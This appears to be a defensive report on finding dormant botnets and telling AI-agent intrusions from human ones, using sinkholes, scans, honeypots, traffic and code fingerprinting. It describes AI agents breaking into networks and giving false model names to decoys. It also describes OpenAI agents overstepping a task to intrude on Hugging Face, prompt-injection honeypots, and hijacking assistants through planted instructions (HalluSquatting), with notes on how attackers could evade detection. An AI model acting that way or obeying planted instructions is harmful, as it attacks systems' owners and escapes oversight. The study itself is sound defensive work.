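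Torpig was a program that stole bank details and passwords from Windows computers. Each infected computer calculated the name of its command server from the date, so the criminals could move to a new name every week. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009), in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, worked out the calculation and found that the criminals had not registered the names for the coming weeks. The researchers bought two names for each of three weeks, starting on January 25, 2009. Some 359 infected computers contacted these names almost a week early, probably because their clocks were wrong.

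The infected computers contacted the researchers' server every 20 minutes. If the server had not sent a valid reply, the computers would have tried a third domain name, which the criminals owned. The researchers sent only a bare acknowledgement, because any other reply might have disrupted an important machine, such as a hospital server. After ten days, the criminals used a separate program on the same computers to change how Torpig calculated its domain names, and the researchers lost contact.

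In those ten days, 1,247,642 IP addresses contacted the server. Torpig also sent an identifier based mainly on each computer's hard disk. Stone-Gross and colleagues used this identifier and a few other details to count 182,800 infected computers, after excluding machines that seemed to belong to other researchers. A single computer could use many addresses, and one used 694, so counting addresses would have overstated the number of infected computers almost sevenfold.

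| Country | Addresses | Infected computers | Addresses per computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.9 |
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.2 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.3 |
| Poland | 44,117 | 6,365 | 6.9 |
| All countries | 1,247,642 | 182,800 | 6.8 |

Italy appears to have the most infections when counted by address, but the United States had more infected computers. Counting addresses can also make a network look too small, since all the devices in a home or office usually share one address. The researchers found 9,336 infected computers on private networks that used 2,753 public addresses.

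The number of computers was 1.3% below the number of addresses in an average hour and 36.5% below it over a day. The hourly difference was small because most computers kept the same address from one contact to the next. The live population averaged about 48,500, roughly a quarter of the footprint.

This accuracy was possible because computers infected with Torpig made contact often. More than three-quarters of them had appeared within 48 hours. If each had made contact only once a month, a ten-day sinkhole would have recorded about a third of them, and every hourly count would have fallen far short of the live population.

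A sinkhole works on a dormant network as long as its devices beacon to a name or address that defenders can take over. Intruders can make the takeover expensive by having the devices generate many names. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that registering every name generated by newer versions of the Conficker worm would cost at least $91 million a year.

### Estimating the size from two lists

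Investigators seldom have both a sinkhole and a reliable identifier. They are more likely to have two incomplete lists of infected devices, and can estimate the total from the overlap. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking one catch and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a telescope detects 2,000 devices, a provider's lookup records reveal 1,500, and 300 are on both lists. The lookup records include 15% of the devices that the telescope detected. If they also include 15% of the whole network, the total is:

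2,000 × 1,500 / 300 = 10,000

The two lists contain 3,200 different devices, so about 6,800 are on neither. Even if every assumption holds, chance could easily make the estimate about 900 too high or too low.

The main assumption is that a device on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Related sources break this assumption, usually because both detect the noisiest devices. Suppose a network of 10,000 has 2,000 noisy devices and 8,000 quiet ones. The first source detects 1,000 of each kind, and the second detects 750 of each kind. The lists are as long as before, but they now share about 469 devices, and the estimate falls to 6,400.

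The method can correct for devices that the sources happened to miss, but not for devices that neither source could detect. If the intruder had another 90,000 compromised devices that never sent anything, the estimate would still be 10,000.

Sources that cover different groups cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If one mostly covers homes in Brazil and the other mostly covers offices in Germany, few devices will be on both lists. An overlap of 100 would give an estimate of 30,000.

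Address changes also tend to make the estimate too high. If the lists record addresses, and half of the 300 shared devices change theirs between the two sightings, only 150 will match and the estimate will double to 20,000. But a provider sometimes gives a listed address to a different infected device, creating a false match. A hundred false matches would raise the overlap from 300 to 400 and lower the estimate to 7,500. Antonakakis and colleagues warn that such reassignments may have inflated the overlap between Mirai's scanning addresses and the addresses that took part in attacks.

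Investigators can reduce these errors by comparing sightings from the same hour or by matching an identifier that stays with the device. A third source also helps, because if the three pairs of lists give very different totals, at least one pair breaks the assumption.

### Internet-wide scans and traffic records: Raptor Train

Defenders can also scan the internet by sending a short request to every public address and recording the responses, which often reveal the maker of a device or the software on a server. Scanning can find a botnet even when it starts no traffic of its own, but only if an infected device or command server responds differently from other machines.

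Antonakakis and colleagues used such scans to learn what kinds of device Mirai had infected. Many infected devices did not answer because Mirai had closed several common services on them. A full scan could also take more than a day, and a device's address might change in that time, so the researchers used only answers recorded within 20 minutes of Mirai activity at the same address. They could identify the device from about a third of these answers.

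Scans were also important in exposing Raptor Train, a network of hijacked routers, cameras, video recorders and storage devices. *Derailing the Raptor Train* (2024), by Lumen's research team Black Lotus Labs, describes an investigation that began in mid-2023 with some compromised routers. The team found that the network had three layers: the hijacked devices, the servers that infected and commanded them, and a few computers the operators used to manage those servers.

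In samples of the implant, the team found domain names that followed a recognisable pattern and led to command servers. Internet-wide scans showed that these servers' certificates, the digital documents that identify them, were unusual in listing a random domain name as both owner and issuer. Lumen's traffic records showed which computers managed the servers and which devices contacted them. The operators' manual sessions took place only during Chinese working hours, Monday to Friday.

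Raptor Train had been running since May 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* credits Black Lotus Labs with identifying it in July 2023, just over three years later. The US government disrupted it in September 2024. The domain name used in its second campaign dated from September 2019 but had no known use until July 2022, so the operators may have planned well ahead.

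Published figures for its size vary widely:

- Black Lotus Labs found more than 60,000 active devices at the peak in June 2023, and an average of at least 30,000 by August 2024.
- The Department of Justice gives more than 200,000 devices in all.
- Tech Newsday's *Chinese Botnet “Raptor Train” Infects 260,000 Devices Worldwide* (2024) reports the figure in its title.
- Hive Pro's *Raptor Train Paradox* says the botnet's database had grown to more than 1.2 million compromised devices by June 2024.

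These figures can all be roughly right. Devices in a sample of about 30,000 stayed in the network for an average of 17 days. To keep 30,000 devices in the network at once, the operators would need about 1,700 new infections a day, or some 630,000 a year, many of them on devices they had infected before. A database that kept old entries could therefore grow past a million entries while the number of devices in the network stayed in the tens of thousands.

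Black Lotus Labs never saw Raptor Train flood a website with traffic, although the implant could do this. The team suspected that the operators were saving the ability for later. It did see the network probe military, government and telecoms organisations in the United States and Taiwan.

The network was also easier to detect because, in most cases, the implant did not survive a restart, so the operators had to keep breaking into devices just to maintain the network's size. A network whose implant survived restarts would need far fewer new infections, which would give researchers fewer chances to notice them.

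A large network can also look legitimate because of its size. Infected devices looked up one of Raptor Train's domain names so often that by August 2024 it was on two public lists of the million most popular domains. Some security tools automatically treat the names on such lists as safe.

Other recently exposed networks also ran for a long time. According to Uren, the KV botnet, which Volt Typhoon used, was active from at least February 2022 until the US government disrupted it in December 2023. QTFY has worked for the Chinese government since at least 2018, and Lumen had tracked its network for only a year before publishing a description of it in August 2026.

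### Grouping devices that behave alike: BotMiner

All these methods work better once researchers have a sample, a domain name or another clue. BotMiner, an algorithm from the Georgia Institute of Technology, needs none. Gu, Perdisci and colleagues designed it on the assumption that members of a botnet communicate in similar ways and do similar kinds of harm. The algorithm groups the devices on a monitored network by how they communicate and, separately, by the harm they do, then looks for devices that fall into matching groups.

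1. The first clustering covers communication. BotMiner merges all of a day's connections from one device to the same destination and port into a single record. It describes each record by four measures: connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second. It divides the values of each measure into 13 ranges and counts how many fall into each, which gives 52 numbers. It first sorts the records into broad groups by the mean and variance of each measure, then divides those groups using all 52 numbers.
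2. The second clustering covers suspicious activity: scanning, sending spam, downloading programs and trying to exploit other machines. BotMiner groups devices by the type of activity and then by its details, such as which port they scanned.
3. To join the two, BotMiner measures how far the groups overlap. It divides the number of devices that are in both groups by the number that are in at least one. If 10 devices scanned the same port, 12 share a communication pattern and 9 did both, the overlap is 9/13, or about 0.69.

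A device's score adds up the overlaps between the groups it belongs to. If A stands for an activity group, C for a communication group and w for the weight given to an activity, the score of device h is:

s(h) = Σ w(Aᵢ) w(Aⱼ) |Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Aⱼ| + Σ w(Aᵢ) |Aᵢ ∩ Cₖ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Cₖ|

The first sum compares each pair of activity groups of different types, such as scanning and spam. The second compares activity groups with communication groups. BotMiner discards devices with low scores and sorts the rest into botnets by the groups they share.

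Gu and colleagues tested BotMiner on ten days of traffic from their own college in late 2007, to which they added recordings of eight botnets. It detected all eight botnets and 258 of the 259 devices in the largest. On the worst day, it wrongly flagged about 1% of the normal devices. These results slightly favor BotMiner because the recording of the largest botnet contained only its command traffic, and the researchers assumed that BotMiner would also have detected its scanning.

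BotMiner cannot detect a dormant network, because every term in the score includes an activity group. A thousand devices could send identical beacons to the same server and all score zero if none had scanned, spammed or attacked anyone. A long delay between an order and the attack causes a similar problem, since the algorithm normally compares behaviour within one day.

Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that BotMiner could miss infected devices if each one receives different orders. They considered this unlikely because sending separate orders would be inconvenient for the person controlling the devices. AI agents weaken that argument, since they could plan a separate task for every device without more human work.

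Another approach uses only the devices' communication. *CoCoSpot: Clustering and Recognizing Botnet Command and Control Channels using Traffic Analysis* (2019) describes a system that recognises command channels, even encrypted ones, by the lengths of their messages, the protocol that carries them and how they encode data. In a test on more than 87,000 command exchanges from over 20 botnets, the system recognised more than 88% of them, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

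CoCoSpot could detect a dormant network that beacons, but it learns from examples of known botnets, so a new kind of channel might not match any of them. False alarms would also be a burden. On the first day of the BotMiner test, the college network produced about 200,000 communication records after filtering and merging. At that volume, a system that wrongly flagged 0.1% of records would give analysts about 200 false alarms to check every day.

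### Home connections for rent

Recent work at Black Lotus Labs shows that researchers can find a new network by its communication alone. In August 2025, one of the team's algorithms flagged more than 10,000 Asus routers that were all in contact with the same few servers. The shared destination prompted the team to investigate, and it found an implant that it named KadNap. When the team published its findings in March 2026, the network averaged about 14,000 devices a day, 60% of them in the United States.

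KadNap's designers tried to hide their command servers. Each infected router finds the current server by querying a chain of other devices, using a version of the system that BitTorrent file-sharing programs use to find one another. Its searches blend in with ordinary file sharing, and the server's address is harder to find and block. But in every sample since August 2025, the chain ended with the same two machines. The routers then contacted one of three or four command servers, which made them easy to group.

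Outsiders did not know at first what KadNap was for. Spur, which worked with the team, linked KadNap's servers to Doppelganger, a service that sells access to hijacked home connections. Customers of such services, known as residential proxies, can send their traffic through a stranger's router so that it seems to come from an ordinary household.

Residential proxies make outside measurements harder to interpret. One customer can scan from thousands of addresses, so a telescope may record one program as thousands of scanners. When many customers use one router, its activity follows no common pattern that a method like BotMiner could group. Government agencies warn in an April 2026 advisory, published through the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), that legitimate customers also use some networks of compromised devices, which makes it hard to tell who is behind an attack.

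Counts of addresses that behave badly therefore depend more on what the customers do than on the size of the network. Researchers can estimate its size more accurately by counting the devices that contact its command servers, as Black Lotus Labs did. They could also rent connections and record the addresses their traffic comes out of. This would give them a second list for the overlap calculation, although the result would be skewed if the service offered some devices more often than others.

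Even while a device is relaying traffic, its controller could be holding it for another purpose and could later send it very different orders over the same command channel. An investigator who traces ten thousand routers to a proxy service has a plausible explanation for the break-ins and may not look for a second one.

Researchers can also follow quite small networks if they know what to look for. JDY, a network related to the KV botnet, grew from about 650 devices to more than 1,500, according to Daily Security Review's *China-Linked JDY Botnet Hits 1,500 Devices Targeting U.S. Military*. Its devices gather information about American military and government networks, so they keep sending traffic to other people's systems. A network of the same size would be far harder to follow if it sent no traffic.

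### A network that neither scans nor attacks

A dormant network may have a fixed command server, or its devices may find one another in other ways. The table shows what each method could detect in either case.

| Method | Behaviour it relies on | Dormant, with a fixed command server | Dormant, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused addresses | Scanning | Nothing | Only members that search for one another at random addresses |
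| Honeypots | Recruitment | Nothing new, but an earlier sample shows where implants call | Nothing new, but an earlier sample may show how members find one another |
| Lookup records | Use of domain names | Lookups of a name that defenders know | Only lookups of names that defenders can predict |
| Sinkholes | Contact with a name or address that defenders can take over | Most devices that beacon while the sinkhole is running | Only devices that call a name defenders can predict and register |
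| Internet-wide scans | Recognisable answers | Command servers, and implants that answer | Implants that answer |
| BotMiner | Similar communication and similar harm | Nothing | Nothing |
| Grouping by communication alone | Repeated, similar messages | Devices that contact the same server | Devices whose messages have a similar shape |

If the devices have no fixed command server but still exchange messages, defenders have two good options. Internet providers can group devices by the shape and timing of their messages. Researchers who have captured an implant can also join the network and request the addresses of other members from each device until they find no new ones. Stone-Gross and colleagues report that researchers mapped Storm, an earlier botnet, this way. Their counts of infected computers were unreliable because uninfected computers used the same system, some participants deliberately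 added false entries, and a bug affected the identifiers.

If the infected devices send nothing and wait for an outside connection, only internet-wide scanning could find them from the outside. This could work only if the implants respond recognisably to connections from anyone but the intruder, which the XZ Utils backdoor did not do. A scan could still list devices with a flaw that the intruder is known to exploit. Defenders could then warn the owners, but they would not know which of those devices the intruder controls.

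The best outside evidence of a network this quiet is likely to be in old connection records. The intruder had to reach every device at least once, and providers may have recorded those connections. Records for the college network in the BotMiner test took up at most 1 gigabyte a day, although a large provider would need far more space. If an owner or a security team finds one implant, investigators can search old records for the server that delivered it and then for every other device that contacted the same server. If the intruder used a different server for each device, or if nobody kept the records, the rest of the network could stay hidden until it next sent something.

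## Telling an AI agent's intrusion from a human's

When defenders find a foothold, they need to know whether a person or an AI agent put it there. If an agent did, a model provider may have records of the intrusion, the intruder may react to a clean-up within seconds, and other devices may have similar traces. Evidence from one device is seldom enough to tell which it was, because a person, a script and an agent can all run the same commands, and many intrusions now involve more than one of these.

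### Unit 42's campaigns

The main field evidence comes from Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) describe campaigns in which attackers automated intrusions with agents that left distinctive traces. According to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the findings, the team tracked more than ten such campaigns between July and September 2026. The targets included government, logistics, manufacturing and education.

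In each campaign, the attackers first planted a web shell, a small program that runs an intruder's commands on a web server, and then handed the attack to an agent. A person chose the objective, such as reaching a payment system or keeping access, and the agent explored the network, collected passwords and moved between machines. The agent also sent structured reports and checked in with the software that coordinated the work. Those check-ins are a command channel, so analysts can look for them with the same methods they use for beacons.

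Because people and agents shared the work, analysts may have to divide one intrusion into stretches and decide who was in control during each.

### Pace, working hours and retries

Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds between commands while a person was in control, and 1.4 seconds once an agent took over. A gap that short rules out a person typing, but not an ordinary attack script, which is just as fast. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) found that most automated attacks on its decoy servers responded in under 1.7 seconds, about the same as the AI agents tested.

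Uneven timing is slightly better evidence. In one of Unit 42's cases, an agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or one every 10.5 seconds on average. If its median gap was also near 1.4 seconds, it worked in quick bursts with much longer pauses between them. A simple script seldom pauses like this, but a person who pastes in blocks of commands might.

Analysts also have to measure pace separately for each session. Akamai reports 17,600 recorded actions in the Hugging Face intrusion over two and a half days, an average of one every 12 seconds. But hundreds of agents took part, so a typical agent may have taken only a few dozen of them.

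An intruder who plans to wait for months would lose little by slowing down. At the human median of 23.9 seconds per command, 800 commands would take about 5 hours and 20 minutes.

Working hours are even weaker evidence. Raptor Train's operators worked only during Chinese office hours, whereas agents can work at any time. But as long as people start the agents and choose their objectives, the activity may still follow those people's working hours. Round-the-clock activity is a sign of either automation or people working in shifts.

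An intruder's response to failure is more informative. A simple script repeats the failed command or moves to the next one on its list. In one campaign, an agent tried five ways to gain administrator rights, and when ready-made tools failed, it built its own on the target machine. In another, a cloud service refused to give an agent credentials through an older interface, so the agent got them through the newer one. If each new attempt addresses the last error message and follows within seconds, an agent is the most likely explanation. A script with many fallbacks could look similar on one machine, but it would repeat the same sequence on the next.

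CraftedSignal (2026), a threat-intelligence feed, suggests searching web server logs for bursts of requests and for logins that are refused and then quickly accepted. This is a reasonable way to find break-ins, but ordinary password-guessing programs and employees correcting a typing error produce the same pattern.

### Generated code and leftover notes

Files an intruder leaves behind can point to an agent more directly. Faisal reports that in every campaign the agents organised their commands under headings set between rows of equals signs and wrote unusually detailed comments. In more than half the campaigns, their scripts contained step-by-step notes on what the agent was doing and why.

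These shares probably overstate how often agents leave such traces. Unit 42 could include only campaigns it had recognised as the work of agents. If an agent left no headings or notes, Unit 42 might have mistaken it for a person or a script.

In September 2026, Unit 42 described an intrusion in which agents used Markdown files (plain text with simple formatting marks) to pass information to one another and from one session to the next. The attacker also told the agent to leave the victim an 80-page report on its security weaknesses. The break-in took under 10 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026). CraftedSignal advises defenders to look for Markdown files and Python cache files in unusual folders. Notes that an agent wrote for a later session would be especially useful because they could list other footholds.

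Traces of AI writing help much more in classifying a known intrusion than in finding an unknown one, because staff also use AI to write scripts. Suppose the telltale headings appear in 90% of scripts left by AI intruders, 3% of those left by human intruders, and 30% of the company's own. If analysts already know that an intruder left a script, finding the headings in it multiplies the odds that the intruder was an AI agent by 30. If they instead search 10,000 scripts for one left by an agent, they will have to check about 3,000 harmless scripts with such headings.

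Generated code also does not prove that an agent ran it. A person can ask a chatbot for a script and run it by hand, or add the headings to mislead investigators.

Occasionally an attacker's mistake reveals that an AI agent carried out the intrusion. breached.company recounts a case that Unit 42 published in July 2026, in which an attacker used the DeepSeek model with Hermes Agent, an open-source program for running agents. The agent accidentally turned its operator's home folder into a public website. Researchers discovered the operation by finding target lists, scripts and logs of the AI's attacks there.

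### Connections to a model, and model files

An agent's connection to its model may never pass through the victim's network. An agent that works through a web shell can run on the attacker's computer and send only commands to the victim's server. Defenders can see the connection to the model on a compromised device only if the agent, or malware that queries a model, runs on that device.

LAMEHUG was an early example of such malware. Ukraine's computer emergency response team documented it in June 2025, when Russian state-sponsored hackers were using it against Ukrainian targets. Mittelsteadt and colleagues explain that LAMEHUG queried a language model for attack commands while it was running, rather than relying on commands written in advance. An analyst who takes such a program apart may find the requests it sends to the model, but not the commands that come back.

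PROMPTFLUX, malware that rewrites its own code every hour, is similarly open to detection because it has to contact an outside model for each rewrite, and the hourly traffic looks like a beacon. An implant could avoid this pattern by contacting a model only when it had a task to do.

A connection to a model service proves little on its own, because many employees use AI tools. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tried to detect agents that employees run without their employer's approval. A program that keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands could be an agent or a software installer. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that involves no AI. Rules based only on behaviour cannot tell the two apart.

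They tested this five times on one Windows computer with 12 simulated agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also identifies the remote service using a list of 184 entries for model services, flagged no twins and detected each agent in most runs. The test was small, and they designed the detector for employees' agents, not for intruders who want to stay hidden.

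The detector will probably miss a brief connection to a model service that shares its delivery network with unrelated websites. It can identify such a service only while Windows has the name lookup cached, which is for one to five minutes. Because it scans once an hour, it has at most about an 8% chance of identifying a single short connection. If an implant made one such connection a month, the detector would take a year or more, on average, to detect one. Central logs of name lookups would record every such connection, but they would not help if the implant used a relay with an innocuous name.

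A device that runs the model itself doesn't need to connect to an outside model service, but staff can check it for the model's files, for programs that run open-weight models, such as Ollama or LM Studio, and for unexplained use of a powerful processor. On a server that has no business running a model, any of these would be strong evidence. The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built ran its model on captured machines, where this check could have exposed it. Most routers and cameras are too small to hold a capable model, so finding none there is not evidence that the intruder was human.

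Most traces of an agent come from the break-in, so inspectors of a dormant foothold have to work with whatever is left:

| Trace | Other explanations | What may remain once the foothold is dormant |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid commands | Ordinary scripts | Entries in old logs |
| New attempts that fit each error | A skilled person, or a script with many fallbacks | Entries in old logs |
| Headings, comments and reasoning notes | A person who had AI write the script | The files, unless the intruder deleted them |
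| Connections to a model service | Approved AI tools | Lookup and connection records |
| Model files | Approved local models | The files, if the intruder keeps a model on the device |

### Decoys that test for an agent

A honeypot for agents gives its visitors something that a script cannot understand and a person cannot answer quickly.

Reworr and Volkov, of Palisade Research, set up decoy servers at ten internet addresses in several countries. They put messages for language models into the login screen, the output of common commands and some of the files. One message described a secret command that included the name of the first US president. A script would not work out the name, and a person would need several seconds to read the message and type an answer. In the researchers' own tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

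In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions and 8 possible agents. One of these had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and followed the planted instructions, but did not reveal its original instructions. Another often took more than 10 seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person who happened to follow the planted instructions. If so, the text test alone would have mistaken a person for an agent.

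Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public dashboard, later showed 16,629,593 interactions. It listed 14 potential agents, which had followed the planted instructions, and 3 confirmed ones, which had also replied quickly enough. That is one confirmed agent in about 5.5 million interactions. The other 11 could have been people or slow agents, since some models spend longer reasoning before they act. An agent that ignored the planted text would not appear in either total. The published study ended in January 2025, so its figures are a poor guide to how common such agents are now.

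Another researcher tried a decoy website with similar hidden messages. Within hours, according to daily.dev's summary, the site received 58 requests in 19 minutes from one address, which the researcher attributed to an agent. The visitor picked fake passwords out of comments in the page's code, switched between several tools and changed strategy partway through. This behaviour suggests an agent, but the address belonged to Tor, an anonymity network in which many people share the same exit addresses, so more than one visitor could have produced some of the variety.

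Planted instructions are also becoming less reliable. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often fail against the leading models, and that they reveal to an agent that it has reached a decoy. The researchers therefore built decoy services whose ordinary access requirements lead an agent to reveal itself. In one, an agent can obtain fake credentials only if it names the model it runs on and writes several short records explaining the change it wants to make.

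The model name an agent gives is useful but often wrong. In 32% of runs, agents gave at least one false name, usually that of a retired model. Agents running on 13 of the 15 models tested gave the name of the same old version of Claude at least once. Taking the first plausible name that was not on a list of common false names identified the right model in 89% of runs.

When there is no believable name, the system examines the writing:

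1. It breaks the agent's text into overlapping sequences of two to five characters, and gives more weight to sequences that are rare in other texts.
2. It averages the results into a single profile for the visit.
3. It compares this profile with stored profiles of known models and chooses the closest.

Using both names and writing, the system identified the correct model out of 15 in 90% of runs on one decoy and 92% on another. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

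Pasquini and colleagues also identified the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. One decoy leaves a request unanswered and records how long the harness waits before giving up. Another test supplies a fake password. Some harnesses mask part of a password before the model reads it, so the agent tries to log in with the masked version. Tests like these identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

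All the visitors in these experiments were agents, so the accuracy figures measure how well a decoy can tell one agent from another, not how often it would mistake a person for an agent. Decoys also stop working once intruders recognise them. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attacking agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included specific clues, and in 19% without them.

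In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky propose slowing the attacker with decoys, including fake credentials designed to attract language models and traps that keep an agent in a loop.

### Identifying an agent from its traffic or its code

Encrypted traffic can also reveal an agent, because encryption hides the content of messages but not their size or timing. A web search followed by a summary, for example, produces a different series of bursts from image generation. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded traffic between users and 50 AI agents. They divided each recording into short, equal intervals, counted the packets and the amount of data in each, and trained a neural network on these counts.

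The system identified the right agent 86.7% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing among 50 agents. Its F1 score was 0.866 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of an agent's sessions that the system correctly identifies with the share of its identifications that are right. The median score stayed above 0.80 when the traffic included agents absent from the system's training data.

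Zhang and colleagues present this method as a threat to privacy. It has limited use against intruders because it needs the traffic between an agent and its user, which in an intrusion is usually the attacker's own connection. The victim sees the traffic between the agent and the target instead. A network provider that carried the attacker's traffic could in principle apply the method, but would face the usual large number of false alarms from millions of legitimate users.

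The code that agents submit to public software projects gives even higher accuracy. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five coding agents. Ghaleb's system used 41 features of the messages, structure and code to tell the five apart, with an F1 score of 97.2%. *AgenTag* (2026) adds 6,618 pull requests written by people to the same collection and describes a method that can recognise agents it has not seen before.

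Accuracy would be much lower on an implant. Ghaleb's most important clue for OpenAI's Codex was the way it writes multi-line commit messages, which malware on a router doesn't have. The main clue for Claude Code was its use of conditional statements, which are part of the program itself and could remain in an implant.

Some coding agents sign their work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) used signatures, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, to identify more than 2.8 million pull requests written by agents. The account name alone was unreliable because some agents submit work under their user's account. A signature can also mislead if one agent has quoted another's text, and an intruder can delete it.

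Code identification is more promising for attacks like the one on XZ Utils, in which the attacker contributed to a public project for two years. It could show that several apparently unrelated volunteers were submitting code from the same agent. But GitHub has millions of legitimate agent contributions, so maintainers would need other grounds for suspicion before treating a shared agent as evidence of an attack.

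### Footholds in an organisation's own assistants

An intruder may not need to bring an agent if the organisation already runs one. Many AI assistants save notes about earlier work and load them at the start of each session. If an attacker gets an instruction into those notes, the assistant may act on it weeks later. ShieldCortex, a security vendor, warns that a compromised agent with persistent memory does not forget between sessions, but it gives no measurements of how often this happens.

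A planted instruction is an unusually hard foothold to detect. It is text, so a search for malicious programs will not find it. The assistant that carries it out already has permission to use the owner's files and accounts, and its connections to a model service are part of its normal operation.

One way to plant such instructions is to exploit models' mistakes. When a developer asks a coding assistant to download a project by name, the assistant often has to work out which GitHub account owns it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that models invented the wrong owner for 92% of recent popular projects. Some of the invented addresses were unclaimed, so an attacker could register them and put malicious instructions there. The study calls this HalluSquatting, and showed that these errors led real coding assistants to download the attacker's text. *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github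 Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) reports that nine popular AI platforms were susceptible.

The 92% figure is not a success rate for attacks, because an attacker can register only some of the invented addresses, and an assistant that looks up the project first may correct the mistake. But the method could recruit many devices without scanning the internet, so a network telescope would record nothing. Defenders could register the most likely false addresses before attackers do, as the researchers did with Torpig's domain names, and count the assistants that request them.

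An inspector looking for a foothold in an assistant would check several places:

- Memory and standing instructions, for entries that no user or administrator can explain. Dated backups can show when an entry appeared.
- Connections to outside tools. Many assistants list these in configuration files, both in the user's own folders and inside individual projects. Canale and Soulis's detector reads only the first kind.
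- The address to which the assistant sends its model requests. An intruder who changed it could route the assistant's work through another server.
- Installed skills, which are add-ons that anyone can publish. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* describes a way to compare what a skill is supposed to do with what it actually does.
- Downloaded code, to make sure that it came from the project's real owner.

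This is a large job because there are so many assistants. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half of developers had installed at least one tool connection of the most common type. Users also forget what they told an assistant to remember, so many unexplained entries will be harmless.

### Identifiers for law-abiding agents

If legitimate agents identified themselves, defenders would have less unexplained traffic to investigate. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which are lasting credentials that are attached to an agent's traffic and can be verified cryptographically by the recipient. They suggest starting with traffic to critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water companies. In a typical design, the agent's provider would sign the credential with a secret key, and the recipient would check the signature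 with the matching public key.

If AI agents carried identifiers, a water company could see which agent had connected and who was responsible for it, and could link its visits over time. A hostile agent can leave the identifier out and pass for a person or an ordinary script. A missing identifier is therefore suspicious only if the company requires agents to have one and has another way to tell that a visitor is an agent. A hijacked assistant would still carry a valid identifier, so staff might trust it at first, but they would know whose assistant it was once they became suspicious.

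Identifiers seem most useful for agents that overstep a legitimate task. Three days after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, it still did not know whose they were. It might have known at once if the agents had carried an identifier. But the identifier could have been lost before it reached Hugging Face, because the agents launched the intrusion from a third party's machine they had taken over, according to Akamai.

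### Whether the habits will last

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to vary their methods so much that recognisable patterns will be harder to establish and will go out of date sooner. The Unit 42 campaigns partly support this. The agents wrote new programs as they went, and Faisal reports that these programs gave no stable fingerprint for linking an attack to a particular group.

But agents that can vary everything do not always do so. After reaching one Windows server, an agent placed web shells in more than 40 locations within half an hour, using only five variants. Fingerprints of all five would match every copy, and if the agent used the variants about equally, a fingerprint of just one would match eight or more copies.

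New code can also have familiar effects. McBroom (2026) argues in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* that security tools that monitor behaviour already stop AI-written malware. McBroom works for Unit 42, whose parent company sells such tools, but the reasoning is sound for an implant that has to start again after a reboot or copy a password database. It is much weaker for an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and then does nothing.

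The obvious traces will probably disappear first, because attackers can read Unit 42's findings and tell their agents to stop writing notes. Writing style may last longer. Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, and the models' writing still helped to identify them, but the researchers did not ask the models to disguise their style, as a careful attacker might.

Habits that come from the harness could last even longer, since an attacker would have to know which details of the software were revealing to remove them. They are also likely to recur across victims if attackers share the same software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes machine-speed intrusions by attackers who used ARTEX and similar ready-made frameworks for running agents.

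Defenders will have to update their descriptions of these habits as new models appear. Pasquini and colleagues' system can add a model from a few recorded sessions without retraining. The old profiles are worth keeping too, because if a network has been dormant for a year, any scripts and notes on its devices will be in the style of last year's models.

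## What model and cloud providers can see

An AI agent cannot act without a model, and a capable model needs a powerful computer. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told Sabin that this dependence should help defenders, calling it "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." An ordinary botnet costs its controller little to run because the hijacked devices do the work, but a swarm of agents needs a model and computing power for as long as it operates. The company that runs a commercial model can watch the agents and cut them off, and an attacker who uses an open-weight model still has to pay for the machines.

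This argument is good for agents that are active but much weaker for a network whose devices are already compromised, because an implant on a router can send beacons for years without using any AI.

### Accounts, prompts and rented machines

A model company knows which account sent each request, when it was sent, and from which internet address. It also knows how the customer pays. Programs usually connect with an API key, a secret code the company uses to identify whom to charge. The company also processes the text of every prompt and answer, although some contracts limit how long it may keep them.

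An agent reveals more to the model company than a chatbot user does. The model cannot run commands, so it produces a tool call, a request that the agent's software carries out. The software then sends the result back to the model, which chooses the next step. The model company handles both the command and its result, which may include the names of a victim's servers or a stolen password. The company may still not know whether the target agreed to be attacked, since professional security testers use many of the same commands. It also cannot see an implant's beacons or anything the attacker does by hand.

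A cloud company knows who its customer is, which machines the customer has started, how heavily they are used and where their traffic goes, but it does not normally read what is on them. Most models run on graphics processors, so days of heavy load on these chips could be a sign of a hidden model, but they could also come from an ordinary AI business.

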